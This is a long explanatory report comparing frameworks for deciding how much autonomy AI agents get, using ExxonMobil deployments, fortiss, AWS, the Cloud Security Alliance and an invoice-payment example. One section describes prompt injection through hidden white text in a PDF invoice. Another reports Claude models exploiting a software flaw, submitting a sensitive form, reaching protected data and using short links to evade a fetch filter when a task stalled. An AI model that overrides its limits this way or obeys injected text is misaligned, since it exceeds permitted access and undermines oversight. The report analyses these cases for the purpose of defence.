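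The first of ExxonMobil's two deployed examples is a system that repairs gaps in the live sensor readings a data platform collects from drilling. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervisor agent sends the request to a specialised agent that locates the gaps, then to another that reads job logs to find the cause. The supervisor then has a third agent start a repair, such as a backfill job, which loads the missing data.

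Each specialist works in short chains of three or four steps, because language models are less reliable over longer ones. A specialist on its own would rate C3. Together, the specialists break a goal into parts and carry out the whole sequence, which makes the system C4. The system does not reach C5 because it does not continuously monitor itself and adapt.

ExxonMobil runs the system at A3. A person watches the results, approves consequential actions and can intervene or reverse them. The company ruled out A4 because an unsupervised backfill job can corrupt other data pipelines that depend on the repaired data, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste a lot of computing power. It went above A2 because people can check the system's output against independent data, the reasoning chains are short and the repairs are reversible. The software also limits how often an agent can repeat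 a step, and it keeps a log that nobody can alter. Zheng and colleagues also consider A2 workable, with the system recommending repairs and people carrying them out.

It is odd to call the repairs reversible and also warn that they can corrupt data further down the line. An engineer can restore a table to yesterday's version, but this does not undo the decisions that people have already made from the bad data. Nor will anyone restore the table while the damage is still unnoticed. A repair is reversible in practice only if

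$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{undo}} < t_{\text{use}},$$

where $t_{\text{use}}$ is the time until someone relies on the data for something they cannot take back. Suppose a backfill job loads pressure readings in the wrong units at 2 a.m. If an engineer spots the error at 7 a.m., before anyone has used the readings, the fix is routine. If it comes to light three weeks later, after a crew has planned a well with those readings, restoring the table won't help much.

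The label matters because A3 lets an agent skip approval for reversible actions. In this deployment, ExxonMobil has a person approve the consequential repairs, but another company could follow the general definition of A3, classify backfill jobs as reversible and let them run without approval. Zheng and colleagues say that reversibility depends heavily on the application and needs careful evaluation, but they give no test for it.

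### The oil-field assistant: C3, run at A2

The second system supports engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 reports a year, including free-text job logs, inspection records and equipment drawings. A supervisor agent passes each question to a specialist, which may query a database, search operating procedures, read a drawing or calculate what size of equipment a well needs. The system rates C3 because it follows an established workflow and sends each question to a single specialist. Unlike the drilling-data agent, it does not make its own plan for reaching an open-ended goal.

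The system could technically run at A3, but ExxonMobil allows it only to advise. The clearest reason is that mistakes have physical consequences. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once a crew has installed the equipment down a well, and a wrong conclusion could put workers in danger. People also have no external source to check the system's answers against, and a correct interpretation often depends on knowledge that experienced engineers have never written down.

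Zheng and colleagues argue that a failure at A2 is only a flawed recommendation, which a human reviewer can catch. Judging by their own account of this system, this is optimistic. If there is no independent source to check an answer against, the engineer may have to go back to the original reports, which is the work the assistant is meant to save. The system checks its findings against fixed rules and the laws of physics, but a diagnosis can be physically plausible and still wrong. A2 makes the engineer accountable for errors, but it is unclear how many the engineer will catch, and the paper gives no error or incident rates for either system.

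Advice is easier to supervise when people can check it later. Miao, Vendetti and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the autonomy framework, describe another ExxonMobil system in *A Machine-Learning-Based Gas Lift Optimization Workflow for Unconventional Fields*. Engineers pump gas into ageing oil wells to help bring up the oil, and too much or too little gas reduces production. Each week the software forecasts the best gas rate for more than 200 wells in the Bakken oil field and shows the results on a dashboard. Engineers then decide whether to change anything, because an adjustment can disrupt an unreliable compressor and make a whole group of wells lose several days of production.

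The software also compares the previous week's forecast with what the wells produced, and alerts its developers if the forecasts stay wrong for several weeks. According to Miao and colleagues, the wells that engineers adjusted produced about 7 per cent more on average. Both this software and the oil-field assistant only advise, but these engineers have a measured record and a specific risk to consider, while engineers who use the assistant have much less information.

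### High stakes without a fixed cap

The framework does not forbid high autonomy in dangerous work. Its one numerical limit, $A \le C$, caps autonomy according to what the agent can do, and is the same for a travel-booking agent and a refinery controller. High criticality lowers the allowed level only if an assessor decides that the risk is unacceptable. A C5 agent could therefore run at A5 in a refinery if the company accepted the risk. Zheng and colleagues say that A4 and A5 need much stronger justification and safeguards, but a company that supplies both may use those levels.

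ExxonMobil's level definitions would not prevent an agent from sending commands to a chemical plant without approval. Such an agent fails the reversibility condition at A3, but A4 does not have that condition. An ExxonMobil assessor would presumably reject the idea early on, but because of the risk process rather than any rule about irreversible actions.

The company also decides how much risk to accept. Its process builds on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, which helps organisations rank risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Two oil companies could therefore apply the same four steps to the same agent and reach different levels without either breaking a rule.

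Leaving this to judgment can be defended. The drilling-data agent can do real damage, but people can check its work, and a blanket rule for important data might have kept it at A2 for little benefit. Some other frameworks calculate a cap from the properties of each action, which is more predictable but depends on which properties they include. Judgment is hardest to defend when the people who would benefit from more autonomy also decide whether its risk is acceptable. The paper does not require anyone outside the company to review that decision.

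Public agencies have come closer to a flat rule for industrial equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the FBI and agencies from six other countries, covers systems that monitor or control physical processes. It warns that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems. It also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. The oil-field assistant is consistent with both points because it leaves decisions and physical actions to engineers. However, the guidance is voluntary and does not completely rule out active control by AI without a human in the loop.

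ExxonMobil automates some physical work. In Guyana, the company and Halliburton, an oilfield services firm, used a system that continuously analysed geological data and automatically adjusted the drilling of an offshore well, according to World Oil's *ExxonMobil, Halliburton deploy closed-loop automated drilling in Guyana* (2026). Whatever level that system would receive under the framework, the oil-field assistant's A2 rating covers only that assistant and is not a company-wide ban on automatic control.

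### Whether two assessors would agree

Zheng and colleagues want the levels to be clear enough that different reviewers reach consistent conclusions about similar systems. They have not yet measured whether reviewers do, and leave variation in ratings to future work.

Studies with comparable scales give some reason to doubt that raters would assign levels consistently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two researchers rated how much 20 participants had delegated to AI on a five-level scale. They gave the same rating in only half the cases, though their ratings never differed by more than one level. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far current AI could automate various tasks and how much human involvement was feasible. Their agreement was 0.54 for automation and 0.51 for involvement, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance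 and 1 is perfect agreement.

In both ExxonMobil deployments, what the agent can do and what it is allowed to do are only one level apart. Trained risk advisors with a questionnaire may well do better than the raters in these studies, who also used different scales, but it would be unwise to assume so.

Assessors can disagree about an agent's capability without changing the autonomy level it is allowed. The oil-field assistant already shows some signs of C4. If an assessor rated it C4, the procedure would start at A4 instead of A3, but the same safety concerns would still lower it to A2. The capability rating changes the outcome only when the ceiling it sets is the limiting factor. A disagreement about acceptable risk can change the allowed level directly. ExxonMobil could measure how much assessors disagree fairly easily by having several advisors assess the same applications separately.

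### The invoice agent under ExxonMobil's framework

The manufacturer's invoice agent would probably rate C3 because it uses tools in a fixed order to complete a task that people have defined. It can therefore be rated no higher than A3.

The agent's usual setting does not quite fit A3. The agent pays without approval whenever the documents match, which A3 permits if the payment is reversible or something limits the damage. The company can cancel a payment for free until 5 p.m., but no one reviews matched payments before then, so no one would know to cancel a wrong one. Once the bank has sent the money, the agent has in effect taken an irreversible action without approval. Such an action belongs at A4, which is above the ceiling for a C3 agent.

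The manufacturer could fix this by having the clerk review payments at 4 p.m. With about 400 invoices a month, the clerk would have about 19 payments to check on a typical working day and an hour to cancel any of them. The list of payments would have to mark suppliers whose bank details had recently changed, so that the clerk could catch the fraud case. With that review in place, the agent could reasonably run at A3.

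If the finance director still found the risk of losing $80,000 unacceptable, the procedure would lead to A2, where the agent prepares payments and the clerk sends them. Zheng and colleagues allow workflows to advance at different times, so the company could keep the large payments at A2 and leave the small ones at A3.

This verdict depends on the C3 rating. If the same agent could also investigate and settle mismatches, an assessor might rate it C4, and the ceiling would rise to A4. The money would be just as hard to recover, but the manufacturer could then keep its usual setting, with no 4 p.m. review, if it judged the possible loss acceptable in its own risk assessment.

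## Two frameworks that separate an agent's scope from its autonomy

ExxonMobil's allowed levels combine scope with autonomy, so there is no obvious level for an agent that touches more systems but asks permission more often. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, by Damir Safin and Dian Balta of the Munich research institute fortiss, grades scope and autonomy on separate scales. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, also defines them separately, but sorts agents into four categories in which both rise together.

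### Two scales from fortiss

Safin and Balta wrote their framework in May 2026 for regulated work, with examples from public offices. Its autonomy scale adapts the five user roles of Feng and colleagues, and its scope scale is new.

| Level | Scope: what the agent can reach and change | Autonomy: what the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works only on material that someone supplies | Operator: commands each sub-task, such as finding the rules that apply |
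| 2 | Uses safe local tools, such as a checker that flags missing fields in a form | Collaborator: edits the agent's draft of a permit assessment and assigns checks |
| 3 | Reads outside sources, such as a case-law database, but cannot change them | Consultant: confirms the agent's plan, such as which statutes come first |
| 4 | Makes changes that people can cheaply undo, such as a pending case note | Approver: signs off a finished case file before the agent writes it to the record |
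| 5 | Makes changes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions, updates to official records and payments | Observer: watches automated compliance checks and reviews the exceptions |

An agent gets one level from each column, and the two levels can differ. In the fortiss framework the observer can intervene, whereas the observer in the original scale has only an off switch.

On the scope scale, an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who authorises it. A clerk's approval, for example, doesn't make a payment easier to recover. At ExxonMobil's A3 level, by contrast, either approval or reversibility counts as a safeguard, so an assessor can substitute one for the other.

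The top of the scale measures how hard a change is to undo, not how much harm the change does, so a $3 refund and an $80,000 transfer are both at scope Level 5. The scale also ranks all reading below all writing, which is questionable for confidential data. An agent that can search a million patient files is at Level 3 and one that can only draft a case note is at Level 4, even though nobody can undo a leak of the patient files.

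### Why scope and autonomy are coupled

An owner can set the two scales to any of 25 combinations, but only some work well, which is why Safin and Balta call the scales coupled. When people are less involved, they have fewer chances to correct errors, so the owner must restrict the agent to actions that the model can handle alone. An owner who accepts lower autonomy can allow a wider scope. Regulation also requires more human involvement as the consequences of an action grow.

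Some simple arithmetic illustrates the trade-off, although Safin and Balta offer no formula. Suppose an agent gets a share $e$ of its actions wrong, people catch a share $c$ of those errors in time, and each missed error costs $h$. The expected loss per action is

$$e(1-c)h.$$

Higher autonomy lowers $c$, the share of errors caught, and wider scope usually raises $h$, the cost of each missed error. If 2 per cent of actions are wrong, a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors and each missed error costs $1,000, the average loss is $2 per action. Removing the reviewer raises it to $20. The owner could bring it back to $2 by reducing the cost of a missed error to $100. This average would be a poor guide for an agent that could do something catastrophic, because it hides rare disasters.

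Safin and Balta describe four configurations:

- **A, the baseline**, has low scope and low autonomy. A person supplies a document, gets a summary back and copies it into another system by hand. This is safe but saves little work.
- **B, the "supertool"**, has high scope and low autonomy. It can update a database record or send a formal notice, but a person triggers every step.
- **C, the autonomous monitor**, has high autonomy but only reads. It scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, which strictly speaking is already a small write.
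- **D, the "transformative agent"**, has high scope and high autonomy. It carries out an entire procurement process and writes to official records at each step, while a person watches without signing anything off.

They consider B and C viable even under strict rules. D would be the most valuable but is currently the hardest to deploy, because models still make things up and the legal requirements are rigid.

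Their chart also has curves that join configurations of equal "operational viability", a qualitative judgement of which designs are preferable under the applicable rules. The curves are a sketch. Safin and Balta assume "no formal relationship" between the axes and leave measurement to future work, so the chart can't be used to find a maximum autonomy level. They also expect a stronger model to make more combinations workable, so a task that needs approval now might run unattended after an upgrade.

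### Six ways to move an agent

The more practical part of the framework is a set of six tactics for changing an agent's position on the two scales.

| Tactic | What the designer does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Makes the workflow wait for a person at a fixed step, however good the agent's output looks | Lowers autonomy |
| Escalation | Has the agent stop when its confidence is low, the inputs conflict or the case is outside its remit | Lowers autonomy for that case |
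| Multi-agent delegation | Hands a sub-task from a person to a specialised agent | Raises autonomy |
| Tool provisioning | Adds or removes tools | Raises or lowers scope |
| Tool fencing | Restricts the targets a tool can address or the values it accepts | Lowers scope |
| Write staging | Has the agent write a draft that becomes official only after a separate release step | Lowers scope from Level 5 to Level 4 |

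Checkpoints and escalation both bring in a person, but escalation works only if something recognises the difficult cases. Relying on the agent itself to recognise them is a serious weakness, since the agents tested in HiL-Bench often failed to ask for information they needed. A checkpoint works even when the agent is confidently wrong, but it requires a person to review all the cases that were fine as well.

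Write staging is useful because the agent drafts updates instead of changing the official record. It can prepare a hundred updates overnight, and someone can discard them all in the morning. But either the record system has to support drafts or the owner has to build a separate holding area.

### Sorting the mail in a public office

Safin and Balta apply the tactics to a public organisation that receives a steady stream of PDFs, emails with attachments, and receipts. The agent has to identify the unit responsible for each item, summarise the item and email it to that unit. The designers started from configuration A and wanted to get as close to D as the rules on data protection and accountability allowed.

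The designers first connected the agent to the existing document system. The agent could read case records and document details, and tool fencing blocked every write that sorting and dispatch didn't need. They then added two necessary tools that the system lacked, one to extract text from documents and one to send email. The email tool moved the agent from reading to writing, which is scope Level 4.

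They then divided the work to match how the organisation's own experts did it, which was to read the title and skim the text. One sub-agent summarises each item. Another combines the summary with the output of older classification software and writes a justification for the proposed unit. It does this for every item, even those no person will review, so that auditors can later trace each decision.

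The main design choice was whether an expert should approve each email. With a checkpoint, the expert would see the classification, summary and justification on a web page before the agent sent anything. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers expected too few misdirected items to justify reviewing every one, so they left the checkpoint out of the production system. Instead, the agent escalates an item to an expert if the classifier's confidence is below a set threshold, and otherwise sends it. This puts the agent at autonomy Level 5 for the easy items and Level 4 for the doubtful ones.

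This is a sensible use of escalation because it relies on a numerical threshold, not on the language model detecting its own uncertainty. Its reliability still depends on how often the classifier is confident but wrong. The paper reports neither that error rate nor the threshold for dropping the checkpoint, so another office could copy the design but would have to work out for itself when to remove the checkpoint.

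The designers also considered write staging and rejected it. They classed an email as reversible because an employee reads it and can correct a mistake. That reasoning holds for a parking complaint misrouted to the roads department, but not for a medical certificate, because the wrong person has already read it by the time anyone notices. So whether this agent belongs at scope Level 4 or 5 depends on what is in the mail.

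The other worked example has a similar problem. An agent turns the eligibility criteria of public funding programmes into executable rules without anyone approving each rule. Safin and Balta place this at Level 4, the level for reversible changes, yet later describe the challenge as "managing the risk of irreversible rule generation". A programmer can correct a bad rule in minutes, but by then applicants may have missed a grant because of it, and they may never find out.

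### The AWS matrix

AWS published its framework in November 2025 to help customers choose security controls. In *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Aaron Brown and Matt Saner of AWS distinguish agency, their word for scope, from autonomy. They argue that agency needs boundaries and permissions, while autonomy needs oversight. AWS calls its four categories "Scopes", although each also covers autonomy.

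| Category | What the agent may do | The same agent as a meeting scheduler | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1, no agency | Read along a fixed path after a person starts it | Suggests free times, and the user books the meeting | Input checks at each step; fixed time and resource limits |
| Scope 2, prescribed agency | Make changes, each after a person's approval | Proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user agrees | Multi-factor login for approvers; signed approvals that expire |
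| Scope 3, supervised agency | Complete a task alone after a person starts it | Books the best time without asking | Boundaries set at the start; live monitoring; automatic kill switches |
| Scope 4, full agency | Start its own work and run continuously | Finds in the meeting notes that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books it | Anomaly detection; a tamper-proof human override; an automatic halt when confidence drops |

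The full list of controls covers six areas: identity, data and memory, logging, controls on the agent and its model, operating boundaries, and tool coordination. The controls in each area get stricter from one Scope to the next. In logging, for instance, a Scope 1 agent needs a local activity log, and Scope 2 adds a record of what people approved. At Scope 3 the owner also records the agent's chain of reasoning, and at Scope 4 software continuously analyses its behaviour.

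AWS also warns that at the higher Scopes, people approve fewer actions but spend much more effort on audits, assessments and more complex controls. A company that moves an agent to Scope 4 to save staff time should account for that work.

### One axis or two

A month later, Ken Huang, who runs the consultancy DistributedApps.ai, published the main criticism in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025). He objects that the four Scopes merge what an agent may do to data with how freely it operates. AWS's own comparison table supports his objection, because it places agency and autonomy on a single scale from low to high. Both are rated the same at every Scope: "none" at Scope 1, "limited" at Scope 2, "high" at Scope 3 and "full" at Scope 4.

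One of Huang's examples is an agent that monitors a company's payments for fraud. It starts its own investigations and runs all day, but it can only flag transactions for a person to review. It doesn't fit Scope 1, where a person has to start the agent, or Scope 4, which assumes the agent has extensive power to change systems. On the fortiss chart, it would be an ordinary autonomous monitor.

Huang also objects to the name "no agency" for read-only agents, because they still choose what to search for and how to combine the results, and can expose personal data in the process. The fraud monitor therefore needs controls such as a cap on queries per hour and an alert when one session opens more than 50,000 customer records. Huang's objection also applies to fortiss, where Safin and Balta regard read-only access as the main reason an autonomous monitor is safe.

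Huang proposes a grid with three kinds of data access (read, write, or both) and three degrees of autonomy. Each is rated from 1 to 3, and multiplying the two ratings gives a risk score from 1 to 9. The grid is an improvement, but the score is less convincing. The fraud monitor scores $1 \times 3 = 3$, while an agent that can write but needs approval for every change scores $2 \times 1 = 2$. Yet Huang argues that the fraud monitor is less risky, because a person might approve a malicious change by the other agent. The score also leaves out how critical the data is and whether anyone can undo a change.

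### Limits an agent can't talk its way past

A scope limit does little if it exists only in the agent's instructions. In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AWS argues that owners should enforce limits with fixed controls outside the agent. One reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, instructions in white text on a PDF invoice may cause an agent to try to pay an unregistered supplier, even if its owner has told it never to do so. A payment system that accepts only supplier numbers from the register would still reject the payment.

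Agents also get around limits when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In some cases, the models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form. In others, they accessed data protected by a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

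The cases Anthropic described in detail arose in ordinary work such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms, according to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026). Most involved what Anthropic calls persistence, where Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of them. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and automatic filters.

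Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases therefore show that agents do this, but not how often. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

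Short links can also get around technical limits, because a filter that checks only the address the agent enters can miss a redirect to a blocked page. The filter has to check the final destination. Forms create a different problem. On the fortiss scale, an agent that only reads the web is at scope Level 3, but an ordinary browser can also submit forms. An owner who wants a read-only agent has to block submissions rather than just label the browser a research tool.

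### Neither framework sets a cap

The fortiss framework doesn't rule out any combination of scope and autonomy, however critical the work. Safin and Balta state that data protection law, the EU AI Act and an organisation's own security policies set "hard limits" on both scales. They don't specify those limits, so a hospital or tax office would have to ask its lawyers which of the 25 combinations it may use. Some of their reasons for doubting configuration D would also weaken as models improve.

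AWS advises customers to be "cautious and selective" about Scope 4 and to start at Scope 1 or 2, which is weaker than a prohibition. The strictest wording is in AWS's overview page, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which requires Scope 4 agents to stay within their designed purpose. That restricts an agent's purpose but not its autonomy, so an agent designed to run a power station unattended would comply.

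The later post on security principles comes closer to setting a cap. AWS expects some boundaries to stay in place for the foreseeable future, even for agents that have earned trust, because the consequences of certain actions are unacceptable. AWS doesn't list those actions, so each company has to write its own list. Neither AWS nor fortiss requires evidence specific to a sector before an agent starts work in it.

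### The invoice agent's payments

Safin and Balta give payments as an example of scope Level 5. If the manufacturer treats matched invoices the way the mail office treats easy items, its agent is at autonomy Level 5 for those invoices and Level 4 for the mismatches it passes to a clerk. Most payments would then fall under configuration D, which fortiss considers the hardest to justify. The same setting was at Level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues.

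Fortiss would expect the company to lower one of the two levels. It could add a checkpoint before each payment, which lowers autonomy, or use write staging, which lowers scope. The agent would then prepare payment orders in a holding queue, and nothing would reach the bank until the clerk released it. The free cancellation period before 5 p.m. is not a substitute, because the bank sends the money unless somebody objects, even if the clerk is ill.

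The clerk might still release the fraudulent $80,000 payment, since the account number matches the register. Tool fencing can help by having the payment tool itself enforce the clerk's approval. The tool could reject any order with a large payment or changed bank details unless it has a release code that only the clerk can issue. The agent could not get around this without breaking into the payment system.

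Under AWS's matrix, the agent's category depends on whether a person starts it. If the agent starts itself whenever an invoice arrives, it looks like Scope 4, despite its narrow permissions. If a clerk presses a button each morning and the agent then pays the same invoices, it is at Scope 3. The possible loss is the same, but AWS prescribes heavier controls for the self-starting agent.

AWS recommends that a person make the final decision on certain actions at first, including financial transactions. That would put the agent at Scope 2, with the clerk approving all 400 payments a month. In the same post, AWS warns that approval becomes a reflex when people are asked for it too often, and advises companies to reserve it for actions with serious consequences. AWS doesn't say how large a payment must be to qualify, so the manufacturer would have to decide whether a $300 invoice needs the same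 approval as one for $80,000.

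## Frameworks that widen autonomy as an agent builds a record

In the frameworks described so far, an agent's record has little effect on its autonomy. ARC gives no credit for it, and ExxonMobil does not specify how much evidence a higher level requires. Two frameworks from the security field make the record the main condition for more autonomy. Under both, even a very capable agent starts with little autonomy because its owner has not yet seen it do the job.

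### From Intern to Principal

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) is the more detailed of the two. Its author, Josh Woodruff, is a research fellow at the Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, and his own company sells help with putting the framework into practice. Under the security approach called "zero trust", no user or system gets access without continual checks. The framework extends this approach to AI agents and has four levels, named after job titles.

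| Level | What the agent may do | Example | Main conditions for reaching the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read and report, without changing anything | Sorting security alerts | None; agents start here |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out once a person approves | Preparing purchase orders | 2 weeks as an Intern; a vulnerability assessment; approval by the technical and business owners |
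| Senior | Carry out approved types of action and notify people afterwards | Customer refunds within limits | 4 weeks as a Junior; over 95% accuracy; a penetration test, in which testers try to break in; approval by the security team as well |
| Principal | Run an approved domain alone and pass on unusual cases | Responding to security incidents | 8 weeks as a Senior; over 99% accuracy; tests with deliberately hostile inputs; approval by a risk committee as well |

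For each promotion, an agent must pass all five "gates": performance, security, business value, incident record and sign-off. Perfect accuracy can't make up for a failed security test, and a single critical incident blocks promotion. Reaching Principal takes at least 14 weeks.

The accuracy figure for Junior agents is the share of their recommendations that people accept, so a reviewer who approves everything without reading it gives the agent a score of 100 per cent. Automation bias can therefore inflate the score used to justify removing the reviewer.

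The Cloud Security Alliance gives one example from practice, an unnamed healthcare IT team that had narrowly avoided an incident with an over-privileged automated workflow. The team's new agent spent two weeks only reading data, then four weeks proposing fixes for people to approve. They accepted more than 95 per cent of the proposals unchanged. The account ends before the agent acts alone, so it provides no evidence about the two upper levels.

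The framework separates trust from capability, but it combines scope and autonomy in a single scale. It maps its four levels to the four AWS Scopes, so Huang's objection to those scopes also applies here. No single level would fit his fraud monitor, which would have an Intern's permissions and a Principal's independence.

### How an agent loses its level

Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. In *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), the compliance software company RuleMesh adds that a critical incident at any level sends the agent back to Intern, and that three minor incidents in one evaluation period demote it one level. The size of the demotion then depends heavily on who decides whether an incident was critical, and that may be the team that wants to keep the agent running.

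Changing the underlying model resets the evaluation entirely. If that means starting again as an Intern, a company that replaces the model every quarter will never have a Principal agent, because 13 weeks is too short to reach that level. The company would have to keep an older model longer or accept more human approval.

Demotion also needs software that can carry it out. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) finds that the company's own toolkit for governing agents fully meets 18 of the framework's 25 requirements and partially meets the other seven. The toolkit can demote agents in several ways, but no single controller coordinates them, so an agent could lose its privileges in one part of the system and keep them in another. The toolkit also holds its baselines of normal behaviour only in memory and loses them between sessions, which is a notable gap in a system meant to judge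 agents by their history.

### Authority by kind of action

The Agentic Trust Framework gives the whole agent one level. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, instead sets a level for each kind of action in each workflow. The kinds are Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. The five levels adapt those for driving:

- **L0, Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **L1, Advisory:** the agent recommends or drafts, and a person acts.
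- **L2, Supervised:** the agent acts after a person approves.
- **L3, Conditional:** the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- **L4, Independent:** the agent acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards.

In a summary for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority because L3 is the first level at which the agent can act without approval.

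One sample workflow cleans up old firewall rules, which control the traffic allowed into a network. The agent may read rules at L4, turn off those unused for 90 days (Write) at L3, and permanently delete rules (Delete) only at L2. The network security lead is accountable for these permissions. A single outage traced to the cleanup should return Write to L2, while two quarters without problems are grounds for raising Delete to L3.

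Write and Delete can be hard to tell apart. Zeltser counts an action as a Write if the agent can undo every change itself, in the same system and with the authority it already has. Cutting an infected computer off the network is a Write because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a process is a Delete because restarting the program does not bring back what was in its memory. Restoring from a backup doesn't count as undoing, since the backup might be missing when it is needed. ExxonMobil's description of its data repairs as "reversible" would be harder to defend under this test.

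Each row lists an accountable person, and only that person may raise an autonomy level, however good the agent's record is. The responsibility belongs to the role, so it passes to a successor when that person changes jobs.

Every row also has an expiry date. If nobody renews it, all grants above L2 fall back to L2, and a person must approve even the agent's reads. Zeltser intends this inconvenience to make the accountable person review the evidence. The expiry date also forces a review when nothing seems wrong. Demotion by incident works only if somebody notices the incident, so without an expiry date, an agent whose mistakes go unnoticed could remain a Principal for years.

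### Whether a good record unlocks everything

The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't list any actions that must always be off limits to a Principal agent. An organisation can leave actions out of the agent's approved domain, but the framework doesn't specify which ones. A Principal agent can even request temporary extra privileges.

Zeltser comes closer to a cap by keeping an action at L2, even for an agent with a clean record, if the organisation can neither limit the action tightly nor undo it quickly. Code whose effects nobody can predict also stays at L2, and a person must inspect each run. Where prompt injection is a risk, Zeltser recommends L2 or lower for any costly or irreversible kind of action, unless the owner tightens the limits.

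However, an organisation can often change the action so that the restriction no longer applies. Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. A person should approve each removal if the agent deletes the emails permanently, but the agent may handle routine removals alone if it moves them to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them. This is a sensible way to give an agent more autonomy because it makes mistakes less harmful, which a longer record cannot do.

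Reavis (2026), the Alliance's chief executive, raised the question of permanent limits in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, five days before the organisation published Woodruff's framework. He sketches a separate scale from Level 0 to Level 5 for discussion, and asks whether any AI should have Level 4 autonomy, with minimal supervision, for financial transactions or operations that could cause irreversible harm. He leaves that answer to each organisation, but considers Level 5, where an agent sets its own goals, unsuitable for any company today because adequate controls don't exist yet.

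A more formal proposal keeps the record and the limit apart. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, has the person or organisation that authorises an agent declare a ceiling on its authority. Evidence then moves the agent's current authority up or down beneath it:

$$A_{\text{current}}(t) \preceq A_{\text{ceiling}}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means "no more permissive in any respect than", so a lower spending limit can't compensate for access to a forbidden account. Good evidence can raise an agent's autonomy to the ceiling but never past it. Shajari's design allows for a ceiling but doesn't specify where it should be for dangerous work.

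### What 500 clean actions prove

Suppose an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate $p$, independently of one another, and someone checks every action. The chance of $n$ actions in a row without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 500 actions without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.6 per cent. That is reasonable for routine work, but at 400 payments a month it could still mean two or three wrong payments a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 actions without an error.

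The Agentic Trust Framework sets a minimum number of weeks but, according to the Alliance's account, no minimum number of actions. An agent that handles ten cases in eight weeks could score 100 per cent, even though the upper bound on its error rate would be 26 per cent. Utah's pilot of AI prescribing instead loosens doctors' review after set numbers of patients.

The bound also applies only to the mix of actions in the record. If five of the 500 were large payments, the bound for large payments alone is 45 per cent. Rare dangers may not appear in the record. Suppose one payment in 10,000 involves a forged account number, and the agent would pay the fraudster every time. The agent would still have a 95 per cent chance of completing 500 payments without a mistake, but at 400 payments a month and $80,000 per fraud, the expected loss would be $3,200 a month.

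The assumption of a constant error rate no longer holds when an agent's model changes. AWS, which describes a similar system of earned and lost permissions, warns that an agent can be accurate one day and make things up the next after a change of model or prompt. The old record still accurately describes the old agent, but Shajari considers both whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to present conditions. In one of Shajari's examples, a severe market disruption makes a trading agent's test results inapplicable, even though the agent itself has not changed. Its authority could then shrink to smaller trades, trades with human approval, or recommendations only.

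Shajari also deals with actions already under way. If the agent's authority shrinks while an order is queued, the system checks the order again before it takes effect and rejects it if its authorisation is out of date. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker, which is evidence that the mechanism can work in software but doesn't show that it prevents losses in real markets.

### How people extend trust in practice

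Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined what users do without a framework for how fast to extend trust. It used data from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from thousands of customers who build on Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data themselves, so Claude classified it and rated each call's risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10.

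New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops or a person steps in), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

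Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may simply have taken time to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

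The study measures how much people trust the agent, but not whether that trust is warranted. Its closest evidence on the latter comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Autonomy and success rose together, though the agent itself was also improving over those months.

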